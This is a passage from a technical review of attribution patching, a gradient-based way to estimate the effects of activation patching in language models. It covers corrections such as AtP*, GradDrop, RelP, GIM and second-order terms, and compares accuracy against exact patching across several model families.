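However, exact patching of a single score also gives almost zero here, because the output stays the same. The AtP* fix gives zero too, since the changes in the attention weights sum to zero and the gradients they multiply are equal. The gradient therefore estimates the exact effect well, and Edin and colleagues are really objecting to the use of that effect as a measure of importance. As with the backup heads in the IOI circuit, changing the parts one at a time misses their combined effect.

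Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), is meant to estimate the effect of changing several scores together. It leaves the forward pass unchanged, but in the backward pass it recomputes the softmax with all the scores halved (a temperature of 2), which makes the weights more even. Positions that had little weight now count for more, and their values of g usually differ from the rest, so the gradient no longer vanishes.

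For example, take weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 with g equal to 1, 1 and 0. The formula gives 0.49 × 0.02 = 0.0098 for the first position. With the scores halved, the weights become 0.454, 0.454 and 0.092, and the result is 0.042. (The true derivative of the flattened softmax is half of that, 0.021, because halving the scores also halves the slope.)

No theory determines what the temperature should be. Edin and colleagues developed this step by trial and error, chose a temperature of 2 from results for Gemma-2 2B on two datasets, and then used it for every model. They acknowledge that a real patch might change only one of the scores, in which case the joint effect is the wrong thing to estimate. Self-repair seems to be common. They found it in every input they examined, on average 65 to 1,200 times per input depending on the model and dataset, though these counts also depend on how similar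 the values of g are required to be.

### Direct and indirect effects that cancel

A component can affect the output directly, through the residual stream, and indirectly, by changing what later layers do. Suppose the direct effect is 3.0 and a later layer offsets most of it with an indirect effect of −2.7, so the exact total effect is 0.3. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 3.0 − 2.97 = 0.03, a tenth of the exact value.

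AtP* includes a second correction for this, called GradDrop.

1. Pick a layer and set the gradient flowing back through its output to zero.
2. Compute the attribution patching estimate for every component.
3. Repeat for each of the model's L layers.
4. Add up the absolute values of each component's L estimates and divide by L − 1.

The divisor is L − 1 because one of the estimates is always zero, namely the one that drops the component's own layer.

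If the example is set in a 12-layer model and the whole indirect effect passes through one later layer, dropping that layer gives an estimate of 3.0, dropping the component's own layer gives 0, and dropping any of the other ten gives 0.03. The sum is 3.3, so the score is 0.30, which matches the exact effect only by coincidence. In a 36-layer model, the same numbers would give a score of 0.11, still almost four times the plain estimate. GradDrop therefore makes a cancelled component easier to find, but it doesn't reliably estimate the size of the effect and it loses the sign.

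Kramár and colleagues argue informally that GradDrop will usually help. Most components' effects depend on only a few later layers, so most of GradDrop's L estimates equal the plain attribution patching estimate, and the average can't fall far below it. The average can rise far above it only if different paths cancel a great deal. Their evidence mostly supports cancellation as the cause of attribution patching's misses. They looked at the three most important neurons that attribution patching missed and GradDrop recovered in Pythia-12B. In two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, as expected if an indirect effect offset most of it. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths.

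GradDrop takes L extra backward passes, or about half that many if intermediate results are reused. It helps less when scores are averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to be specific to a prompt. Kramár and colleagues leave it out of their proposed method for edges because scoring edges already separates many of the paths.

### Normalisation, activation functions and gates

Another approach is to treat part of each nonlinear function as a constant during the backward pass. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, do this systematically. Their method, relevance patching, keeps the attribution patching formula but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an older technique for explaining a network's output:

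estimated effect = (corrupted activation − clean activation) · propagation coefficient on the clean prompt

LRP works backwards from the output, dividing it among the inputs of each layer so that the total stays the same. Each type of layer has its own rule for this division. RelP takes the same number of passes as attribution patching.

| Part of the model | Rule | What it treats as constant | GPT-2 and Pythia | Qwen2 and Gemma 2 |
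|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layers | 0-rule | nothing, so this is the ordinary gradient | used | used |
| LayerNorm or RMSNorm | LN-rule | the divisor | used | used |
| Activation function (GELU or SiLU) | identity rule | the factor that multiplies the input | used | used |
| Gated MLP | half-rule | half of the product | no gates | used |
| Attention | AH-rule | the attention weights | not used | not used |

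Only the gated MLPs of Qwen2 and Gemma 2 need the half-rule. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not test Llama, but its MLP layers are also gated, so it should need the same rules as Qwen2. None of the rules covers Gemma 2's cap on the final logits. The AH-rule is available for all of these models, but Rezaei Jafari and colleagues left it out of their tests. RelP as tested therefore still uses the ordinary gradient for the attention softmax and should have the same trouble with saturated attention.

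Whether a rule improves on the gradient depends on the size of the patch. Kramár and colleagues worked this out for normalisation, using a toy model that only divides a vector by its length. The table applies their formulas to a clean vector of (1, 0). The error is the distance between the estimated and true outputs.

| Patched vector | Error with the ordinary gradient | Error with a constant divisor |
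|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1), a small change | 0.012 | 0.094 |
| (0, 1), a large change of direction | 1.00 | 0 |

They found that a constant divisor is better when the two vectors are more than 60 degrees apart, except in some cases where the patched vector extends further than the clean one in the clean vector's direction. When the angle is smaller, a constant divisor is often worse. Patching the whole residual stream can easily change its direction by more than 60 degrees, but patching one head usually can't. The LN-rule should therefore help most with the residual stream, and it could make the estimates for single heads worse.

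Gemma 2 might be an exception. Its extra normalisation step divides the summed output of a layer's heads by the size of that sum, and a single head makes up much more of the sum than of the residual stream. Patching a head may therefore change the sum enough for a constant divisor to help, but this would need testing.

GIM also treats the divisor as constant, but Edin and colleagues do this to exclude the rescaling of other components. When a patch removes a component, that rescaling can hide part of the removal's effect. Exact patching includes the rescaling, so GIM again estimates a different effect.

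The identity rule involves a similar trade-off. GELU, the activation function in GPT-2 and Pythia, is x·Φ(x), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The ordinary gradient is the slope of the curve at x. The identity rule instead uses Φ(x), the slope of the line from the origin to that point on the curve.

| Change in the neuron's input | True change in its output | Ordinary gradient | Identity rule |
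|---|---|---|---|
| −0.75 to 0 | 0.17 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| −0.75 to 2 | 2.12 | 0.002 | 0.62 |
| 2 to 1.5 | −0.55 | −0.54 | −0.49 |

GELU has its minimum near −0.75, so the gradient there is almost zero and a gradient-based estimate misses even a large change. The identity rule does much better, though it still captures less than a third of the change in the second row. The ordinary gradient is slightly more accurate for a small change on the steep part of the curve.

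Edin and colleagues explain the half-rule with an example. Suppose a model multiplies two factors, 4X and 5X, that both depend on the input X. Their product is 20X², so at X = 3 the product is 180 and its slope is 120. If a patch sets X to 0, the product falls by 180, but the gradient predicts a fall of 3 × 120 = 360. The gradient estimate adds the change through each factor as if the other factor had stayed the same. Halving the estimate gives exactly the right answer.

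But a corrupted prompt rarely sets an activation to zero. If X falls from 3 to 2, the product falls by 100. The gradient predicts 120, and half of that is 60, which is less accurate. In this example, halving helps only if the patched value is less than half of the clean one. Edin and colleagues also point out that a component may affect one factor more than the other. If it affects only one, the ordinary gradient is right and halving introduces an error. The rule can also change the ranking of components, because it divides the estimated effect by eight when the effect passes through three gated MLPs but leaves it unchanged when the effect goes straight to the output.

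GIM halves the gradient where queries multiply keys, where attention weights multiply values, and in gated MLPs. GPT-2 and Pythia have no gated MLPs, so only the first two apply to them.

The identity rule and the half-rule are both exact for a patch to zero because LRP is designed to divide up the whole output, with each component's share equal to its full activation times its coefficient. RelP multiplies the same coefficients by the difference in activations between two prompts, and the argument that the shares add up to the output does not cover that case. The main evidence for RelP is therefore its agreement with exact patching in tests.

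### Frozen attention in attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic go further in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) and treat all of a model's attention weights as constants to build attribution graphs, which map how the model arrived at its answer to one prompt. They first replace the MLP layers with a separately trained network whose units, called features, are easier to interpret. They then fix the attention weights and normalisation divisors at their values for that prompt, and add a correction for whatever the replacement network gets wrong.

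The remaining operations between features are linear, so the input to each feature is exactly the sum of the contributions from earlier parts of the graph, and the attribution itself involves no approximation. However, the simplified model matches the real one only on that prompt, and the two can respond differently to a patch. Ameisen and colleagues compare the simplified model to a Taylor approximation, which is accurate near one point and gets worse further away.

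The graphs also leave out why the model attends to one position rather than another. In one example, a model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The word "National" has very little influence in the graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because it mainly affects where the model attends. Freezing attention in ordinary attribution patching would give every query and key a score of zero, and these are the components that the first part of AtP* is meant to score correctly.

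### Curvature in the rest of the network

Each of these corrections addresses one kind of nonlinear function. Zhang and Wang instead measure how everything between the patched activation and the output makes the metric curve.

Suppose a patch changes an activation from a to a + δ. Let f(t) = M(a + tδ) be the metric after making a fraction t of the change. Then

- f′(0) = ∇M · δ, which is the attribution patching estimate
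- f″(0) = δᵀHδ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of M with respect to the activation

Taylor's theorem gives the change from t = 0 to t = 1:

exact effect = ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

Zhang and Wang's correction adds the second term to the estimate. If H changes by at most L₃ per unit of distance along the path, the remaining error is at most L₃‖δ‖³/6, where ‖δ‖ is the length of the patch. For small patches, halving the length cuts the error of the plain estimate by a factor of about four and the error of the corrected estimate by a factor of about eight.

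The quantity δᵀHδ can be computed without the full Hessian, which has 16,384 entries for a single head in Llama-3.1-8B. Taking the dot product of the gradient with δ and differentiating the result with respect to the activation gives Hδ, known as a Hessian-vector product. The dot product of Hδ with δ then gives δᵀHδ.

The main drawback of the correction is that it needs an extra backward pass for every component, because each has its own δ. Exact patching needs only one forward pass per component, so measuring a component's exact effect takes less compute than correcting its estimate. Zhang and Wang mainly compare their compute requirements with those of integrated gradients, which makes the correction look more efficient than it is.

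In their later work on correcting estimates with a few exact measurements, Zhang and colleagues also try a way to estimate the curvature with less computation. They give each component's patch a random sign, compute one Hessian-vector product for all the components together, and multiply each component's result by that component's sign. The average over many random draws is the correct value of δᵀHδ for each component. A single draw can be far off because it also includes interactions between components, though averaging more draws reduces this noise. In the earlier example M = a·b, neither component has any curvature of its own, but every draw gives either +1 for both or −1 for both.

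#### Does the curvature come from the component or from later layers?

For attention heads, Zhang and Wang's claim that the main error comes from later layers is true almost by definition. A head's output comes after its own softmax, so any curvature must come from later steps. Kramár and colleagues could get a large improvement by recomputing the softmax because they were scoring queries and keys, which come before it.

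The claim is less convincing for MLP neurons. Let z be a neuron's input, h = f(z) its output, and N(h) the metric as a function of that output. By the chain rule,

second derivative of M with respect to z = N″(h) · f′(z)² + N′(h) · f″(z)

The first term contains the curvature of the later layers, and the second contains the curvature of the neuron's activation function. Zhang and Wang compared the total with f″(z) alone. They found almost no correlation (r = 0.04), and using ½f″(z)δ² as a correction gave errors of more than 750%. But the printed correction omits N′(h), which measures how much the neuron's output affects the metric. There is no reason to expect f″(z) to predict the error without that factor, so the test doesn't rule out a local correction that includes it.

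Their other results suggest that a neuron's own curvature matters a lot. The second-order correction reduced the error by 56–67% for neurons scored before the activation function, but by only 2–7% for neurons scored after it. If most of the curvature came from later layers, the correction should help in both cases. Kramár and colleagues score neurons after the activation function because the metric is closer to linear there.

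#### The reliability score

Zhang and Wang also use the second-order term to warn of bad estimates. Their reliability score is the size of the correction divided by the size of the estimate:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 |estimate|)

Despite the name, a high score means that the estimate is unreliable. The correction is negligible when R is close to 0, but the error could be as large as the estimate when R is around 1. Computing R requires the same Hessian-vector product as the one-step correction, so it gives the correction as well. R is therefore mainly useful for deciding which components to measure with a more accurate method, such as exact patching.

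The sigmoid example from the previous section, M(a) = 10 · sigmoid(a), is a useful test.

| | a from 6 to 0 | a from 0 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact effect | −4.98 | 4.98 |
| Attribution patching estimate | −0.15 | 15.0 |
| Second-order term | −0.44 | 0 |
| Estimate after one correction | −0.59 | 15.0 |
| Reliability score R | 3.0 | 0 |
| Estimate after a five-step correction | −4.88 | 5.08 |

For the change from 6 to 0, R correctly flags the estimate as unreliable, but the correction removes less than a tenth of the error. The curve is nearly flat at 6, so its second derivative there is a poor guide to how steep it becomes closer to 0.

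When the input goes from 0 to 6, the score R is 0 even though the estimate is three times too large, because the second derivative of a sigmoid is zero at its midpoint. This could easily happen in a real model, since an attention weight of 0.5 is at the midpoint of its sigmoid. If a patch to a key moves that weight close to 1, the softmax contributes almost nothing to R.

This is consistent with Zhang and Wang's theorem, under which the relative error differs from R by at most αR, where α = L₃‖δ‖³ / (3|δᵀHδ|). The theorem excludes cases where δᵀHδ is zero, for which Zhang and Wang recommend the bound on the remainder, L₃‖δ‖³/6. Here L₃ is 1.25, so the bound is 45, about nine times the exact effect. Adding the next term of the Taylor series doesn't help either, because that term is −45 and would change the estimate from 15 to −30.

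#### Correcting in several steps

A better solution for large patches is to divide the change into K equal steps and apply the second-order correction at each one:

estimate = Σ [ ∇M(a_k) · δ/K + δᵀH(a_k)δ / (2K²) ], where a_k = a + kδ/K and k runs from 0 to K − 1

With K steps, the bound on the error falls to L₃‖δ‖³/(6K²), so doubling K divides the bound by four. In the sigmoid example, five steps bring the estimate within about 2% of the exact effect in both directions.

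The second derivatives may not be worth computing, though. Averaging ordinary gradients at the midpoints of the same five steps gave 4.98 in the previous section, which is more accurate. The standard error bound for this midpoint rule is L₃‖δ‖³/(24K²), a quarter of the bound for the multi-step correction, and the rule needs one backward pass per step instead of two. So in theory, integrated gradients with well-chosen points should do at least as well with less compute.

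### Why the size of the errors has to be measured

Mathematical analysis can identify which steps in a model cause errors, and often the direction of those errors. For example, GPT-2 has no gated MLPs, so none of its errors come from them. But the size of an error depends on the model's weights and on how far a patch moves each activation, and both depend on training.

Zhang and Wang estimated L₃ by computing Hessian-vector products at three points along each patch, for 20 prompts in two models.

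| | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Typical (median) L₃ | 0.0014 | 0.0002 |
| Median L₃ by layer | falls from 0.065 in the first layer to 0.0001 in the last | about 0.0001 to 0.0009 throughout |
| Median length of a patch | 0.73 | 4.81 |
| Median error after one correction | 0.000018 | 0.00035 |

After correction, the typical error is about 19 times larger in Gemma than in GPT-2, because Gemma's patches are over six times longer and the remainder can grow with the cube of the length. The longer patches outweigh the benefit of Gemma's Hessian changing less per unit of distance. Zhang and Wang suggest that grouped-query attention and gated MLPs explain why L₃ varies less across Gemma's layers, but they did not test this. The actual error exceeded the estimated bound in 18% of cases in GPT-2 and 5% in Gemma, because checking three points can miss where the Hessian changes fastest.

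Zhang and colleagues correct the estimates by measuring some of the errors directly. Their method, Guided-AP, exactly patches a small sample of components on a prompt, chosen to cover the whole range of estimated effects. It then adds the sample's median error to the estimates for all the other components. If four of these have errors of −0.4, −0.3, −0.3 and −0.2, adding −0.3 to their estimates reduces the average size of the error from 0.3 to 0.05. If half of the errors are positive and half negative, the correction has little or no benefit.

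The method can also learn a separate correction for each component from earlier prompts on the same task. The average correction may not show which estimates to check, because errors in opposite directions cancel. For example, a component whose error is +1 on half of the prompts and −1 on the rest needs no correction on average, but it is a good candidate for exact patching.

These patterns vary between models and tasks. On factual questions, the learned corrections reduced the error in components' average effects by 75–79% in both Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. On IOI, they increased this error by 52% in Qwen2.5-7B. Zhang and colleagues think the increase may have occurred because they measured components mainly on prompts where the estimated effect was large, and the errors on those prompts may not have been typical.

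## Comparisons with exact patching in several families

The most direct way to check attribution patching is to compare its estimates with the exact effects. Researchers have done this in GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen, Gemma and Llama. The estimates are close to the exact effects for some components and almost unrelated to them for others, and agreement varies as much within some families as between families.

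A comparison with exact patching shows how well an estimate matches the effect of patching one component at a time, for a particular baseline and set of prompts. It can't show whether that effect is a good measure of importance, or whether the top-ranked components could produce the behaviour on their own. Methods designed to estimate a different effect, such as GIM, can also score badly even if they estimate that effect well.

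### Early tests on edges and on Pythia

In 2023, Syed and colleagues compared estimated and exact effects for edges in a four-layer, attention-only transformer, using a task that involves completing the documentation of a Python function. They chose this model because patching every edge of GPT-2 small exactly would have taken too much compute. The estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the exact effects (R² = 0.27), which corresponds to a correlation of 0.52. MLP layers can't have caused the poor fit, since the model has none.

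The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, which mostly reflects the weak correlation (0.52) between the estimates and the exact effects. The slope of a least-squares line is the correlation times the ratio of the two standard deviations, so the ratio here was close to 1, meaning the estimates and the exact effects were about equally spread out. The slope therefore doesn't support Syed and colleagues' conclusion that attribution patching makes edges look about twice as important as they are.

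Attribution patching's estimates were far from the exact patching results for a few edges, all of which started at the model's embeddings. When Syed and colleagues moved one of these edges gradually from its clean to its corrupted value, the metric rose quickly at first and then levelled off, so the slope at the clean end greatly overstated the total change. They suspect that a mixture of two embeddings is an unusual input for the model, and that the estimates are more accurate for edges between later components.

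Kramár and colleagues ran the first systematic test in 2024, on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They scored each MLP neuron and each head's query, key, value and output separately at every token position. The prompts were an IOI pair, the pair about Barcelona and Beijing, a pair of unrelated text fragments, 120 further IOI pairs, and a set of prompts that the model should continue with "a" or "an". The metric was the log-probability of the correct next token.

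They counted how many forward passes a researcher would need to find the K most important components by going down the estimated ranking and patching each one exactly. Suppose attribution patching ranks the three most important components 1st, 2nd and 500th. Finding the top two then takes two exact patches, and finding all three takes 500. They did not measure how close the estimates were to the exact effects.

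On this measure, attribution patching did better than every alternative Kramár and colleagues tried, including patching components in random order, in random subsets and in blocks. Their improved version, AtP\*, did better still. A small minority of badly underestimated components accounted for most of the compute, which fell considerably when the goal was to find 90% of the top components instead of all of them. Attribution patching was only somewhat less effective on the unrelated text fragments, so it doesn't seem to need carefully matched prompts.

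These results depend only on the ranking of the estimates, so the compute required would be the same if every estimate were ten times too large. Kramár and colleagues say they have no evidence on the size of the effects. They thought their results would probably carry over to other model families but had not tested any.

### Correlations in eight models

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested four families in 2025. They created 100 pairs of IOI prompts in which the second prompt swaps the two names. They used the logit difference as the metric, patched the residual stream, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs, and computed the Pearson correlation between estimated and exact effects. The table compares plain attribution patching with RelP, their variant, which replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation.

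| Model | MLP outputs: plain | RelP | Attention outputs: plain | RelP | Residual stream: plain | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.962 | 0.753 | 0.968 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.551 | 0.993 | 0.961 | 0.982 | 0.671 | 0.884 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.461 | 0.965 | 0.740 | 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 | 0.967 | 0.981 | 0.986 | 0.728 | 0.898 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 | 0.948 | 0.879 | 0.903 | 0.695 | 0.874 |
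| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 | 0.981 | 0.933 | 0.965 | 0.684 | 0.922 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.395 | 0.569 | 0.230 | 0.549 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.956 | 0.391 | 0.769 |

RelP has the higher correlation in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The exception is the attention outputs of GPT-2 small, where plain attribution patching has a slightly higher correlation (0.979 versus 0.962). The plain estimates for attention outputs are generally already good, so RelP makes little difference to them except in GPT-2 large and Qwen2-7B.

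**MLP outputs.** The correlation between plain attribution patching and exact patching ranges from 0.006 in GPT-2 large to 0.910 in Gemma-2 2B. One large error can make the correlation very low even when most of the estimates are accurate. Suppose five MLP layers have exact effects of 2.0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. If the estimate for the first layer is 0.25 and the other four are exactly right, the correlation is only 0.14.

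Something like this probably happens in GPT-2 small. Nanda found that attribution patching does badly on the model's first MLP layer, which acts as an extension of the embeddings. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues later showed that RelP's estimates for this layer are much closer to the exact effects. A researcher could also avoid the problem with little extra compute by patching this layer exactly.

The plain correlation for MLP outputs averages 0.70 in the three models with gated MLPs (Qwen2-0.5B, Qwen2-7B and Gemma-2 2B) and 0.35 in the five without, so the table gives no evidence that gated MLPs make the results worse. The gates might still cause errors that other differences between the models outweigh.

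In Gemma-2 2B, attribution patching correlates well with exact patching on attention and MLP outputs, but the correlation is only 0.391 on the residual stream. RelP raises this to 0.769, the largest residual-stream improvement among the eight models. This fits the prediction that RelP's constant normalisation divisor should help most on the residual stream. However, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues applied all of RelP's rules together, so the improvement could also come from the rules for activation functions or gates.

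Both methods do poorly on Qwen2-7B. Even RelP's best correlation, 0.622 for MLP outputs, means that its estimates explain only 39% of the variance in the exact effects. With the same rules, RelP reaches correlations of 0.92 to 0.98 on the smaller Qwen2-0.5B, so a good result in one Qwen2 model is weak evidence that RelP will work in another. Saturated attention, which RelP as tested does not correct, is one possible cause of the poor results on the 7B model, but nobody has checked this.

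### Errors on the most important heads in five families

Zhang and Wang (2026) tested attention heads in five families. Their main measure, the top-5 relative error, is the average absolute error of the estimates for the five heads with the largest exact effects, divided by the range of exact effects across all heads. If the exact effects range from −0.5 to 1.5 and the average absolute error on those five heads is 0.4, the top-5 relative error is 0.4/2, or 20%.

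The metric was the log-probability of the correct next token. For IOI, the corrupted prompt swaps names. For the other two tasks, completing a year and recalling a fact, it replaces the token at position 3 with a random one. The table gives top-5 errors in percent for 14 combinations of model and task.

| Task and model | Prompts | Plain | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients | GIM |
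|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **IOI** | | | | | | |
| GPT-2 small | 100 | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 54.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 280 | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 | 34.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 50 | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 24.8 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 50 | 16.5 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 25.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50 | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – | 30.6 |
| **Year completion** | | | | | | |
| GPT-2 small | 200 | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 | 41.4 |
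| Pythia-410M | 200 | 35.7 | 25.6 | 21.5 | 24.6 | 39.7 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 50 | 7.4 | 0.6 | – | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 200 | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 | – | 21.2 |
| **Factual recall** | | | | | | |
| Pythia-410M | 55 | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 | 75.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35 | 41.6 | 35.8 | 32.1 | 32.0 | 63.3 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 55 | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 | 77.7 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 55 | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | – | 89.5 |
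| Llama-3.1-8B | 55 | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | – | 71.4 |

Both corrections add second-order terms to the estimate, one in a single step and the other in five. Integrated gradients here averages the gradient over ten points while moving one head at a time. Zhang and Wang considered this too much compute for the two largest models.

Attribution patching can miss an important head even when its error is only 18%. In GPT-2 small, head 11 of layer 4 has the seventh-largest exact effect on IOI, 0.765. Attribution patching estimates it at 0.174 and ranks it 27th, so a researcher who checked only the top 20 would miss it. The one-step correction raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The other 19 heads in the exact top 20 are also in attribution patching's top 20.

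#### Task and model

Plain attribution patching has an error of 15–22% on IOI in all five families, and 42–69% on factual recall. In each of the four models tested on both tasks, the error on factual recall is 2.7 to 3.1 times the error on IOI. Qwen2.5-1.5B has the lowest error on both tasks, followed by Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Pythia-410M. The model therefore seems to matter too, but less than the task, since Pythia's error is about 1.5 times Qwen's on IOI and 1.7 times on factual recall.

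Year completion varies more between models, from 7% to 44%. The lowest figure, for Gemma-2 2B, is hard to interpret because the task needs a two-digit number that is a single token, and Gemma splits such numbers into digits. Zhang and Wang give this as the reason for leaving some results in that row blank, and it is unclear how they obtained the others. Without Gemma, the range is 20–44%.

The gap between IOI and factual recall also appears when comparing only which heads rank highest. On IOI, 78–88% of the five heads with the largest exact effects are also in attribution patching's top five, compared with 31–47% on factual recall.

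However, Zhang and Wang also corrupted the prompts differently in the two tasks. Swapping two names leaves a normal sentence, but a random token can turn it into nonsense. The higher errors on factual recall could come from the task, the corruption or both. They also tested 49 factual prompts with a more natural change, replacing "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum", but reported the errors on a different scale, so these results don't show which explanation is right.

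#### Errors that remain after averaging the gradient

Integrated gradients leaves only about 3% of the error on IOI in GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5-1.5B, but it leaves 32–64% on factual recall. In this test, it should remove almost all of the error on either task, because it moves the same head along the same path as the exact patch.

Ten steps may be too few if the metric changes abruptly along the path. However, increasing the number of steps from 10 to 35 on IOI in Pythia-410M raised the error slightly, from 17.3% to 18.5%. Some of the error may therefore not come from the linear approximation. For example, the exact patch and the estimate might cover slightly different positions, or rounding errors might matter when the effects are small.

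This affects how to read the gap between the tasks. Integrated gradients reduces the error by a similar number of percentage points on both:

| Model | Reduction on IOI | Reduction on factual recall |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 5.1 | 4.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11.6 | 9.6 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 9.9 | 11.1 |

Almost all of the gap between the tasks is therefore error that remains after averaging the gradient. This breakdown is only rough, because average absolute errors aren't additive. Still, it is too early to conclude that transformers are three times less linear when recalling facts than when identifying names. One test would be to increase the number of steps on a few factual prompts until the estimates stop changing, then check whether they match the exact effects.

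#### Where corrections make the estimates worse

The one-step correction reduces the error in 13 of the 14 cases. In the other, IOI in Pythia-410M, it raises the error from 22% to 47%. Zhang and Wang attribute this increase to patches that are too long for a single second-order step. Splitting the correction into five steps lowers the error there to 18%.

The correction fails for Pythia-410M on IOI, although it helps that model on the other two tasks and helps the other four models on IOI. A correction that works on one task in a new model may therefore fail on another task in the same model.

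GIM has a larger error than plain attribution patching in 12 of the 13 cases Zhang and Wang tested. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the error rises from 18% to 55%. The exception is year completion in GPT-2 small, where the error falls from 44% to 41%. GIM also finds fewer of the most important heads. For factual recall in Llama-3.1-8B, its top five heads include 24% of the five with the largest exact effects, compared with 46% for plain attribution patching.

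This is not surprising, since GIM is designed for the joint effect of several changes. But in a smaller comparison, with 20 prompts on Pythia-410M, GIM looked better than plain attribution patching. It reduced the error on attention heads from 4.4% to 2.6%, while AtP\* reduced it to 2.9% and the one-step correction to 1.0%. These errors are much smaller than the top-5 errors because the comparison covered heads in general, not just the five most important.

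### Why the numbers can't be combined

Averaging these results by family in one table would be misleading because they don't all measure the same components. For example, Syed and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52, close to the 0.50–0.51 for Pythia's MLP outputs. The two results aren't comparable, because Syed and colleagues measured edges in a model with no MLP layers, while the Pythia result is for whole MLP layers.

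#### The measures ignore different errors

| Measure | Errors that don't affect it |
|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | All estimates too large or too small by the same factor |
| Number of exact patches needed to find the top K | Any error that leaves the ranking unchanged |
| Top-5 relative error | Any error on a component outside the true top five, including false alarms |
| Median relative error | Large errors on a minority of components, even the most important ones |

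The median error and the top-5 error differ greatly. For Pythia-410M on 55 factual prompts, Zhang and Wang report a median error of 4.1% for attention heads and a top-5 error of 68.7%. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the figures are 5.4% and 41.6%. The estimates are close to the exact effects for most heads, but not for the few that a researcher is looking for.

How useful a correction looks also depends on the error measure. In the same test on Pythia-410M, the one-step correction reduces the median error by 72% but the top-5 error by only 4%, from 68.7% to 65.6%. The 72% figure is correct but would mislead someone who wants to find the main heads behind a behaviour.

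Averaging over prompts also matters. On individual prompts, attribution patching finds the top five heads of Gemma-2 2B more reliably on IOI (87%) than on factual recall (47%). But when Zhang and Wang averaged each head's absolute score over the prompts and then compared the full rankings, attribution patching put about 86% of pairs of heads in the right order for factual recall and 83% for IOI (Kendall correlations of 0.72 and 0.65).

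In their work on Guided-AP, Zhang and colleagues use another measure, the mean absolute error over all components. They compare estimates with exact effects in Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters.

#### The components differ

Zhang and Wang also report median errors for several types of component, in percent:

| Component | GPT-2 small | Pythia-410M | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
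| Attention heads | 5.1 | 4.1 | 5.4 | 7.4 |
| MLP neurons, before the activation function | 32.8 | 35.2 | – | – |
| MLP neurons, after the activation function | – | 4.3 | – | – |
| Outputs of whole MLP layers | – | – | 45.6 | – |
| Residual stream | 42.1 | 45.4 | – | – |

Error varies much more between component types (rows) than between model families (columns). A researcher who compared attention heads in GPT-2 with MLP layers in Qwen would find a ninefold difference in error and might conclude that the model family caused it, even though the errors for heads are almost the same in both families.

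Both Nanda and Kramár et al. suspected that attribution patching would do worse on larger components, because patching them changes more of the model at once. The results for the residual stream and whole MLP layers support this. Neurons are the smallest components in the table, but attribution patching has small errors on them only after the activation function, where the metric is closer to linear.

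#### The corruptions and metrics differ

Changing the type of corruption can alter the error as much as changing the model, and in different directions. Zhang and Wang compared a random-token baseline with baselines of activations from a different prompt and of zero.

| Model | Random token | Different prompt | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 7.4 | 16.1 | 18.3 |
| Pythia-1B | 42.6 | 12.8 | 13.8 |

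Attribution patching looks almost six times more accurate in Gemma than in Pythia when the baseline is random tokens, but slightly less accurate with either of the other baselines. The 42.6% figure comes from only 320 measurements with unusually large patches, so it may not be typical, but a researcher who used only random tokens could not have known that.

The output metric seems to matter less. For neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M, the median error was 33% with the raw logit of the right answer, 39% with the logit difference and 41% with the log-probability. The confidence intervals overlap, though one would expect a higher error with log-probabilities, since the final softmax adds another nonlinear step.

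### Family or size?

Even within a single study, it is hard to separate the effect of model family from that of model size. In their main comparison, Zhang and Wang tested GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, Pythia with 410 million, Qwen with 1.5 billion and Llama with 8 billion. Only Gemma appears in two sizes, and only on factual recall, where the error is 52% for the 2B model and 61% for the 9B model. This 9-point difference within one family is about as large as the 10-point difference between Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2 2B. Zhang and Wang say their results across architectures are not a controlled comparison.

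The correlations from Rezaei Jafari and colleagues are more useful here because three of the four families appear in more than one size. Agreement for attention outputs gets worse with size in all three:

| Family | Smallest model tested | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.979 (small) | 0.461 (large) |
| Pythia | 0.981 (70M) | 0.879 (410M) |
| Qwen2 | 0.933 (0.5B) | 0.395 (7B) |

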